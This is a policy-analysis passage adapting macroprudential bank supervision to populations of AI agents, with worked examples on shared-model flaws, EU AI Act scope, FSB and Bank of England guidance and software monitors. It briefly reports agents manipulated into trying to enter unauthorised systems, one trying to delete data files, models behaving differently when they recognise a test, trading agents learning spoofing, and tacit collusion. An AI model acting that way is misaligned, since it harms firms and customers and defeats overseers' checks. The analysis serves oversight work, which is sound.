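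Kress and Zhang (2024), law professors and former Federal Reserve lawyers, argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* that most of the "macroprudential" rules adopted since 2008 are only "supersized" versions of microprudential ones. They include stress tests, liquidity rules and the regulation of non-bank firms in this group. In their view, the countercyclical buffer, the capital surcharge on the largest global banks and mortgage reforms come close to being macroprudential but fall short. They consider only two reforms fully macroprudential: limits on a bank's exposure to any single counterparty, and central clearing, in which a hub stands between the two sides of each trade and guarantees both.

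The fire-sale example illustrates their objection to stress tests. If a test held bond prices fixed, each bank would appear able to restore its capital ratio by selling some bonds, but the test would miss the fall in price when all five sell. Assuming a deeper recession would make the test harsher but would still leave out the banks' effects on one another.

Crockett would answer that a familiar instrument can still be macroprudential, depending on how the supervisor calibrates it. Kress and Zhang partly agree. They say that many of the tools could serve macroprudential purposes if policymakers used them differently, and they acknowledge that the reforms have made the system more stable. Tucker is more positive about stress tests, which force bank examiners and economists to study threats to the system together. But the criticism is a useful warning for AI policy, because a longer and stricter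 safety test for each model would also be a supersized microprudential tool. It would not show how a million copies of the model respond to one another.

### When the two supervisors want opposite things

Jon Danielsson and co-authors, writing for the economics site VoxEU, expect the two kinds of supervisor to clash at times. During a crisis, the microprudential supervisor wants lenders to demand more collateral, while the macroprudential supervisor worries that borrowers will have to sell assets to provide it. After a crisis, both want banks to hold more capital.

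Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and has borrowed $90 million to hold $100 million of bonds. Its lender requires it to fund 10% of its holdings itself. If the lender raises this to 20%, the fund has to sell $50 million of bonds even if their price hasn't moved. This makes the lender safer, but if many lenders do the same, the sales push down the price of the bonds that secure all their loans.

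Danielsson and co-authors argue that banks have reason to play one supervisor off against the other. In good times, they say, banks like microprudential rules because the rules keep out new competitors, and dislike macroprudential limits on profitable activities. In a crisis, banks favor the macroprudential supervisor, who wants to keep the system running, over the microprudential supervisor, who penalizes them.

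Tucker replies that the two bodies can be at odds only in a badly designed system. If the law defines a bank's safety by what its failure would do to the system, and the system-wide body can overrule the other on the content of the rules, they have no reason to conflict. This settles who decides but doesn't make the choice easier, because even a single committee with a single objective would have to choose between a safer lender and a smaller fire sale.

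Preparing in good times makes the conflict less severe. The FPC released its countercyclical buffer after the Brexit referendum and again at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so that banks could absorb losses without cutting lending more than the economy warranted. This works only if banks are willing to use the released buffer. UK banks keep capital above their requirements, sometimes by several percentage points of risk-weighted assets, partly because running down certain buffers triggers automatic limits on payments such as dividends. The FPC now wants a single releasable buffer without those limits, ideally by international agreement.

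### What carries over to AI agents

The reasoning behind macroprudential supervision does not depend on money. Hockett (2015) points out in *The Macroprudential Turn* that a financial system includes the relations between its parts, so supervising every part does not amount to supervising the system. A population of AI agents also includes such relations, so it would be the same fallacy of composition to assume that supervising every agent amounts to supervising the population.

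Externalities, which are harms that a decision does to people who had no part in it, carry over too. A firm that lets its agents act with less human review saves money on reviewers, while other firms may bear much of the damage from a fault that spreads. This is the kind of externality Tucker describes. Shared exposures are at least as plausible among agents as among banks. Nagaraj and Lee borrow the standard model of correlated loan defaults, in which one common factor, the state of the economy, makes many borrowers default together. In their version, the common factor is an attack or a faulty update.

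The FPC has begun to apply this reasoning to AI agents. In November 2026 it noted that agents acting as intended could still speed up deposit withdrawals or shifts in investments if they respond to the same information in the same way. It also judged that use of such agents in the financial system's most important functions still appeared limited, so it was describing a possible future risk.

Much of routine supervision also carries over. US bank supervisors expect a bank to keep an inventory of its models, have independent experts challenge them, and monitor them after approval. Nagaraj and Lee find a counterpart for each of these steps, with reservations. Challenging a model is harder when attackers adapt to its defences, and when the model may recognise a test and behave differently.

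### Is there anything like capital?

Capital is the main instrument of both kinds of bank supervision. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, and they give three reasons.

The first difference is that a bank's losses are all in money, so one pool of capital can cover them all. An agent might lose money, leak customers' records and break the law in the same session, and there is no agreed rate for converting one of these harms into another.

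A dollar of capital also absorbs a dollar of loss whether the loss comes from mortgages or bonds. The protections around an agent, such as human review, limits on its permissions and the ability to undo its actions, are not interchangeable in this way. For example, spare reviewers cannot restore a deleted database. The amount of harm that each unit of protection absorbs can also vary. In an illustrative simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the first units of review capacity each reduced a measure of extreme losses by about $4,100, and the last units each reduced it by about $600.

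Their third reason is that capital can cover only losses that money can repair. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, for example, a reserve fund cannot make them private again.

This last contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a banking crisis isn't fully reversible either. Tucker notes that a collapse can leave the economy on a lower path for so long that there isn't enough wealth left to compensate everyone who lost. Tucker therefore wants the state to enforce prudence in advance rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards, when the banks at fault may be unable to pay. Supervisors require capital partly to prevent this lasting damage.

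Capital also gives a bank's owners something to lose, which discourages reckless lending. A deployer that had to set money aside for the harm its agents might do would have a similar incentive to be careful, even if the money could not undo the harm. Capital's effect on incentives may therefore carry over more widely than its ability to absorb losses, which carries over only for financial harm.

### The case for prevention over detection

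If no buffer can repair a catastrophe, the alternative is to make it impossible. Nagaraj and Lee formalize this as a theorem. In their account, a deployer has three kinds of control. *Review* catches harmful actions, *reversal* undoes them or limits their reach, and *prevention* removes the agent's ability to take them, for example by denying it permission to make irrevocable payments.

With enough review and reversal, the deployer can shrink recoverable losses almost to nothing. What remains is the irreversible part. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least θ and occurs in a share p of sessions. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall at level τ cannot be less than

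θ × p/(1 − τ).

In their illustrative example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.6% of sessions, and the deployer cares about the worst 1% of sessions. Six in ten of those worst sessions are therefore catastrophes, and the average loss across them is at least $30,000. The deployer will accept $2,500. More reviewers or better backups cannot reduce the loss to that level, so the deployer has to prevent catastrophes.

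The conclusion assumes that review cannot stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption and describe it as a claim about how a particular system is built, which its designers have to defend case by case. If review blocks the action with probability q, the minimum falls to 1 − q times its former value. Review that stopped 92% of catastrophes would reduce the minimum from $30,000 to $2,400, within the deployer's limit. In the simulation, most catastrophes cost more than the minimum and the figure to reduce is about $148,000, so review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet that limit.

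Whether the assumption holds depends largely on timing. It is reasonable if an agent can send an irrevocable payment on its own and a human reads the log the next morning, but wrong if the agent has to wait for a human to approve each payment. Counting that approval as prevention would rescue the theorem, but reduce it to little more than the claim that a control must act before the damage is done. Nagaraj and Lee's own first simulation doesn't make the assumption, since its reviewers block nine out of ten harmful actions that they examine, including catastrophic ones.

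That simulation provides a better argument for prevention. Reviewers miss some actions and can examine only a limited number, so even with plenty of review, about 0.066% of sessions end in catastrophe. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that handles a thousand sessions a year, but over a million sessions it means about 660 catastrophes. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any control with a fixed failure rate. It gives a system-wide supervisor a reason to care about prevention that the owner of a few agents may not have.

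### Speed, records and boundaries

Banks change more slowly than populations of AI agents can. A large book of bad loans takes years to build up, which gives the FPC time to notice, and the committee reviews its countercyclical buffer every quarter. A company can start thousands of copies of an agent in a day, and a developer can change the behaviour of every copy with one update. Nagaraj and Lee recommend repeating the approval process for each new version of a foundation model, because a single update can alter how often agents fail, how far the damage reaches and how easily anyone can repair it.

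Banking has a partial answer to speed. The FPC keeps its buffer at 2% in normal times because risks might build up faster than it could raise the rate. A supervisor of agents could likewise require some spare capacity at all times instead of waiting for warning signs. When agents are copies, a developer who finds a flaw may also be able to repair all of them in hours, an advantage banks lack because they have no comparable fix for bad loans.

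Supervisors of agents also have no balance sheet to inspect. A bank's accounts list what it owns and owes in a standard form, so a supervisor can add up all banks' exposure to commercial property. For agents, Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that records how many steps each agent takes between human checks, how far its actions reach and how easily someone can reverse them. A supervisor cannot add these entries up to a total. They can also understate the danger, because an attacker may activate permissions that an agent has never used. Bank accounts have faults too, as the 2 points for poor risk measurement in the FPC's benchmark show, but they give supervisors a figure they can correct.

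UK regulators will collect some of the missing information. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require financial firms to report the outside suppliers they depend on, which should reveal when many firms rely on the same one. The FPC also wants firms to be able to trace which agent took an action, on whose behalf and with what permissions.

The last difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Tucker argues that supervision has to cover anyone who can use up a sizeable part of the shared resource, since otherwise risky business moves to firms outside the rules. Banking has never fully solved this problem, but banks need licences, so supervisors start with a list of them. Most people and companies can run an AI agent without a licence, often from another country. The UK can extend its oversight to suppliers by designating them as critical third parties, and the Treasury added five in November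 2026. The FPC expects this regime to deal with only some of the risks from advanced AI.

These gaps would matter if regulators adapted the mortgage cap to AI agents, for example by requiring that no more than 30% of the agents that make payments run on the same foundation model. To enforce the mortgage cap, regulators need a list of lenders, an agreed definition of a risky loan and a count of all new mortgages. For the agent rule, they would need to know who operates payment agents, whether a thousand copies of one agent count as one or a thousand, and what the 30% is a share of.

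## Which harms should a system-wide supervisor own?

A system-wide supervisor is a public body responsible for the stability of the whole agent population, not the quality of each agent. It should own the part of a harm that no firm or existing regulator can see or has enough reason to prevent. Knowing which of the four classes a harm belongs to is not enough to identify that part. For example, tacit price collusion is a clear case of interaction harm, but competition authorities already police cartels. A flaw in a shared model can cause harm without any interaction between agents, but somebody still has to count the firms that depend on the model.

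Owning a harm means answering for it in public. The owner watches for the harm, decides how much is tolerable and afterwards explains what went wrong, though another body may repair the fault.

### Four possible remits

The narrowest remit would cover only interaction harms, which arise between agents that are each sound. Its advantage is a clear boundary, because model regulators test models and sector regulators inspect firms, which leaves these harms to the system-wide supervisor. This report constructed the position by supposing that a legislator turned the definitions of Darius and colleagues or Bisconti and colleagues into law. Both groups wrote their definitions to define a field of research, not a supervisor's powers.

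If a system-wide supervisor could act only on harms caused by interactions between agents, it could not address harms caused by flaws the agents share. It would also have to establish the cause of a harm before it knew whether it was allowed to step in. When 60 purchasing agents overpay on the same morning, for example, investigators may need weeks of replays to learn whether the agents influenced one another.

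A wider remit would cover every system-wide harm that falls outside the firm responsible for it, including harm from common exposure and contagion. The argument for it, which draws on Tucker's comparison of financial stability to a common pasture, is that firms neglect harm they don't bear, however it arises. This position is also constructed, but it is similar to existing views. Nagaraj and Lee, for example, want financial stability supervisors to limit shared exposures.

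Almost any harm affects outsiders to some degree. One way to narrow the supervisor's remit is to include only harms that would shrink if the same failures happened on different days. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $50 each, they lose $500,000 whether it takes a morning or a year, so a consumer regulator can deal with it. If customers withdraw $400 million from the bank in the earlier example, the bank can pay them all over three days but not within an hour. The test fails for an agent that runs a national payments hub, because its failure would be serious on any day.

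A third position would leave everything to model-level and sector regulators, which already have legal powers, trained staff and knowledge of the business. Bank supervisors prepare for runs whether customers withdraw money through agents, through apps or in person. A new body might also spend years watching for a risk that never arrives, since the financial system's most important functions rely little on agents so far. This position is also constructed, though much current practice is close to it.

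Its weakness is that nobody adds up the risks across sectors. Suppose a hospital regulator, an energy regulator and a bank regulator each find that 20 of their firms would need the same contractor to recover if the same model failed. The contractor can help 30 firms at once, so each regulator is satisfied, but all 60 firms would need help at the same time.

The fourth position concerns the supervisor's powers and is compatible with a narrow or a wide remit. A system-wide body would monitor the population and make recommendations but would not control firms directly. The Bank of England's FPC is the nearest example, although it also has some binding powers. Such a body would provide the missing view of the whole system without giving each firm another regulator to obey. But a run by agents could be over in minutes, and the body's advice can go unheeded for years, as the FPC's recommendation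 on pensions regulation has.

### Who can see it, who can act, and who lacks the incentive?

Three questions help to assign a harm. The first is who can see it, which depends on whether one firm holds the evidence or it has to be combined from many. The second is who can act on its cause by changing a model, a permission, a link or a limit. The third is who could prevent the harm but has too little incentive to do so because they would bear only part of the loss. A system-wide supervisor has the best claim when those able to act can't see the whole harm and wouldn't bear most of the loss.

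| Harm | Who can see it | Who can act on its cause | Whose incentives fall short | Suggested owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deceptive agent at one firm | Developer and deployer, through tests and logs | Developer and deployer | Deployer's, if customers bear the loss | Model and sector regulators |
| A fault in the agent that runs a payments hub | Hub operator | Hub operator | Operator's, since others bear most of the loss | Sector regulator, to a standard set system-wide |
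| A flaw in a widely used model | Developer sees the defect; nobody sees all the dependence | Developer, and firms that could keep a backup | Both | Model regulator for the defect, system-wide supervisor for the dependence |
| Trading models that all lean towards buying | Only someone who compares many firms' orders | Firms and developers | Firms', since each wants the best model | System-wide supervisor |
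| A compromise that spreads between firms | Each firm sees only its own part | Deployers and operators of shared workspaces | All of them | System-wide supervisor for the spread, sector regulators for each firm's defences |
| Tacit price collusion | Whoever can compare sellers' prices and costs | Sellers and makers of pricing software | Sellers', since they profit | Competition authority |
| A deposit run by customers' agents | Central bank, across all banks | Banks, agent providers and the central bank | Each customer's, since leaving first is safer | System-wide supervisor, with the bank supervisor |
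| A retry storm | Operator of the overloaded service | The same operator, and the agents' owners | Agents' owners' | Operator, unless the service is critical |

The deceptive agent is one of the easier harms to assign, because a firm can find such problems by itself. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one tried to delete data files. DIGIT took the case from guidance by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. The insurer could correct the weakness if it came from its own instructions, but if it came from the foundation model, other firms would have it too, and the case would move to the third row of the table.

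The retry storm is an interaction harm that one party can largely handle. The service's operator sees the duplicate requests, can discard them, and loses business if it doesn't. A public body would need to step in only if many other services depended on that operator.

By contrast, no deployer controls the branching ratio of a spreading compromise, and a firm that pays for better defences mostly protects other people's agents. A system-wide supervisor could estimate the ratio from many firms' records and warn when it approached 1. Each sector regulator could check how well its own firms' agents resist bad instructions.

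Limiting the system-wide supervisor to harms that arise from interactions between agents would therefore divide the harms in the table badly. The supervisor would be responsible for price collusion and retry storms, which others are better placed to handle, but not for the shared flaw, the shared leaning and the spreading compromise, which most need a supervisor that can see the whole system.

### A flaw in a widely used model

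The shared flaw is the hardest case to divide between supervisors. Suppose that 240 firms pay their suppliers through agents built on one model. The developer updates the model every month, and each update has a 1% chance of stopping all 240 agents for a day. A firm whose agent stops loses $1 million. Bank staff can make payments by hand for up to 50 firms. The suppliers of each firm beyond those 50 go unpaid and together lose $3 million.

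A bad update costs the firms $240 million. The bank staff can't help 190 of these firms, and their suppliers lose another $570 million, for a total of $810 million. If the same 240 failures happened on different days, the staff could deal with each one and the suppliers would lose nothing. The $570 million is therefore the part of the harm that belongs to the population.

The developer's regulator can find the defect by testing the model, but no test will reveal the $570 million loss. The developer knows its direct customers, but may not know what their agents do, which of them have backups or how many payments bank staff can make by hand. Some firms may not know the model has changed. The Financial Stability Board's June draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warns that suppliers may replace the model inside a product without adequate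 notice. Only a body that collects information from developers, firms and banks can work out the full loss.

One remedy is for the developer to run extra tests, which would cost $2 million per update and halve the chance of a bad update. The other is for a firm to keep a backup agent on a different model, which would cost $300,000 a year.

Neither remedy looks worthwhile to those who would pay for it. The tests would save the 240 firms an average of $1.2 million per update, less than the tests cost. Including suppliers' losses raises the saving to $4.05 million. A backup would save its owner an average of $120,000 a year. It would save the owner and its suppliers together $480,000 a year, as long as more than 50 other firms would still fail.

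A model regulator that counted only users' losses would not require the tests, and a sector regulator that looked at one firm at a time would not require the backup. If a system-wide supervisor told both regulators about the suppliers, each would have good reason to act, but they should not both do so.

| Remedy | Cost of remedy per year | Average losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $97.2 million | $97.2 million |
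| Extra tests | $24 million | $48.6 million | $72.6 million |
| Backups at 190 firms | $57 million | $6 million | $63 million |
| Both | $81 million | $3 million | $84 million |

Either remedy is better than nothing, but requiring both costs $21 million a year more than requiring backups alone. Once 190 firms have backups, bank staff can help the other 50, so the tests would prevent little additional harm. The regulators would have repeated the fallacy of composition, since each rule makes sense only if the other regulator does nothing.

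Someone therefore has to compare the remedies, and only the system-wide supervisor has the information to do it. This doesn't require power over the developer or the firms. The supervisor could recommend that no more than 50 firms go without a working backup and let sector regulators choose which ones, much as the UK's mortgage cap leaves the choice of lenders to others.

The ranking depends on the backups not sharing the flaw. If half of them did, a bad update would stop 145 firms and cost $430 million. The yearly total, including the price of the backups, would be $108.6 million. That is worse than doing nothing, and the extra tests would be the better choice. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the supervisor needs to measure how often they fail together as well as track who uses them.

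If only 40 firms used the model, bank staff could help all of them after a bad update and no supplier would go unpaid, so the model regulator could deal with the flaw alone.

### What the EU AI Act means by "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term *systemic risk* for risks from single powerful models. Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. It significantly affects the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

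The Act does take some account of dependence. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold partly on the basis of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. But we cannot tell from this count whether businesses use the model to draft emails or to move money, or whether they could switch to another.

The Act also places duties on each developer separately. A developer could study how copies of its own model affect one another, but it could not examine its rivals' models or the agents that other firms have built. The threshold does not track the risk to a population of agents either. A small model that runs a million shopping agents could fall below it, while a much larger model used by three laboratories would exceed it. There may be good reasons to cover the larger model, such as the risk that it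 could help someone design weapons, but they are unrelated to the number of agents.

Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibited uses, wider legal grounds for processing data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. An online summary by Record of Record, written before the final vote, listed the core duties of general-purpose model developers as unchanged.

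The amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This avoids duplicate supervision when a developer sells its own agent, but it doesn't cover 240 firms building their own agents on someone else's model, where dependence is hardest to see.

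The Act's use of "systemic risk" is reasonable for its purpose, which is to make developers of dangerous products take more care. But the term may lead legislators to assume wrongly that the Act fully covers shared dependence, contagion and interaction. It covers them only as far as a single developer can see and control them.

### Guidance for firms and a question about the system

The FSB's June draft guidance comes closer to naming population-level risks. It warned that firms relying on common models, data or infrastructure could behave alike and so amplify herding and procyclicality. It also noted that several agents may interact in unanticipated ways even without colluding.

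But the 12 practices it recommends are voluntary and meant for individual firms. Four cover how a firm governs its use of AI, and eight cover how it chooses, tests and monitors particular systems. One is to consider how concentrated the firm's supply chain is. A board can do this by listing the firm's suppliers, but it won't learn from that list how many competitors use the same ones.

The final version, published in October 2026, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also drops a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

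Approval triggers are a good defence against one agent making a large mistake, but they do much less against many agents each making a small, sensible decision. If every agent needs approval to move more than $1 million, 10,000 customers' agents could each withdraw $40,000 from the same bank within an hour without needing approval. The total of $400 million would be enough to exhaust the cash of the bank in the earlier example. A trigger low enough to catch these withdrawals would require a human to approve 10,000 ordinary transactions in that hour.

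Blaming the FSB for this would be unfair. It has no power to bind anyone, and according to the draft, the practices are also meant to encourage supervisors to coordinate and share information. The practices are a microprudential tool, so a country that adopted all 12 would still need someone to assess the total risk across the system.

The Bank of England has come closer to saying so. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. By November it had discussed launches of consumer agents in other countries and whether interactions between agents could reinforce themselves. It concluded that "individually intended actions could nevertheless produce destabilising collective outcomes", including through interactions between agents at different firms. Controls within firms would have to evolve, and someone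 would need to assess whether system-level safeguards were adequate.

By that judgement, sound agents do not guarantee a sound system, but the committee did not say what the safeguards should be, who should run them or whether they should cover shared models as well as interaction. Elsewhere in the same record, it treated shared technology and suppliers as a separate threat and noted that the system can still have weaknesses when each institution is resilient. These concerns fit the wider remit better than one limited to interaction.

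The Bank is also working with firms to identify the minimum payment and market activities that must continue after a severe disruption. It plans a Systemic Resilience Council of senior Bank and industry representatives to coordinate action. In a speech in June 2026, Breeden asked whether the financial system can observe and contain agents' behaviour, not only whether each firm uses its models well. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails. One example, a switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash, would go beyond monitoring and recommendation.

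### Supervision by software

Some researchers think human institutions are too slow for this work and would build part of the supervision into software. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers for finance. The first would be software that runs beside each model and blocks harmful actions within milliseconds. The second would combine data from all of a firm's models, and the third, run by regulators, would combine anonymised data from many firms. Independent auditors would provide the fourth.

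Their main example is *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel in order to move the price. Trading agents have learned to do this in simulations when told only to maximise profit. Suppose an agent at one firm places large buy orders that it will cancel, and an agent at another sells at the raised price. Neither firm's records contain both the buy orders and the sale, but the regulator's layer could match them and flag the case for a human to investigate. Kurshan and colleagues describe where existing detection methods could fit into the layers but do not test the complete system.

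The regulator's layer could also issue compulsory updates to firms' controls. This would solve the problem of slow recommendations but create a new common exposure, because a faulty update sent to every firm at once could stop all their agents, much as the CrowdStrike update stopped computers. Kurshan and colleagues recognise the danger of a single central layer and want several independently designed ones. Sending each update to a few firms first would also help, though it would be slower.

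Anonymised totals are also subject to the reflection problem. They might show that agents at 50 firms sold the same shares at the same time, but not why. To find out, an investigator would need to know which agents were involved and what they had seen. This is one reason to want the traceability that the FPC has asked for, even if a supervisor normally sees only totals.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a different kind of software in *Institutional AI*. A public rulebook would list forbidden actions, and a monitor would check agents' action logs and messages against it. Agents that broke the rules could be warned, fined or suspended, then returned to active status if they behaved well. The monitor would not need to look inside any model, so the same rules could apply to agents from every developer.

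Fines have to outweigh the gains from collusion. In the earlier pricing example, each shop earns $300 a day more when both keep prices high than when they compete. Each shop's fine must therefore exceed $300 a day if the monitor always catches them, or $1,500 for each day they are caught if it catches them one day in five. The proof in *Institutional AI* covers only what an agent would gain by breaking a rule alone. A shop that raised its price alone would lose customers, so by that measure no fine would be necessary. To deter collusion, the supervisor has to consider what each shop gains when both raise their prices.

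Automatic suspension could also cause harm if one flaw made many agents break the same rule at once. Suspending one payment agent protects its owner's money, but suspending 240 could leave thousands of suppliers unpaid. The penalty for each agent would then have to depend on how many others were already suspended, which only someone monitoring the whole population could know.

### Gaps, duplication and blame

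A remit that is too narrow leaves gaps between regulators, even when each does its job. The FPC may find shared dependence among banks, but it oversees only the financial system. The UK's new reporting rules will cover suppliers to financial firms, but not suppliers to hospitals or supermarkets. No comparable body monitors agents across the whole economy, so a model that looks moderately popular in each sector could be essential to the country without any regulator noticing.

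The problems with too wide a remit are less obvious. If a system-wide supervisor approved every model, it would repeat the work of model regulators with less expertise. Its approval would also give developers and deployers an excuse. Suppose an approved agent at an approved bank empties a customer's account. The bank can point to the model regulator's tests, the model regulator can point to the system-wide supervisor's approval, and the supervisor can point to the bank's instructions. The customer needs one party to be liable, and the FPC has said that authorities need to settle questions of liability and redress quickly.

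The supervisor's judgement might also suffer. If the public blamed it for every rogue agent, it would have reason to assign staff to the cases that make the news. Slow changes, such as a rising share of payments running on one model, would get less attention because no customer complains about them. Borio expected something similar of bank supervisors.

Dividing responsibility by the kind of decision would avoid much of this. In the payments example, the system-wide supervisor would be responsible for setting the limit of 50 firms without backups. Sector regulators would be responsible for keeping the number within that limit, each firm for whether its backup works, and the developer and its regulator for the defect. If 80 firms turned out to have no backup, the sector regulators would be at fault. If only 50 had none and suppliers still went unpaid, the supervisor would have set the limit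 too high.

The wider remit with limited powers therefore looks like the best starting point, except for fast-moving crises. Recommendations can deal with dependence that builds up over months, but they are too slow for a crisis that lasts an hour. For those cases, the supervisor would need either a narrow emergency power, such as Breeden's market-wide switch, or automatic limits that firms and regulators have agreed in advance. The body that designed such a limit would also have to answer for the harm the limit caused by stopping agents that were working properly.
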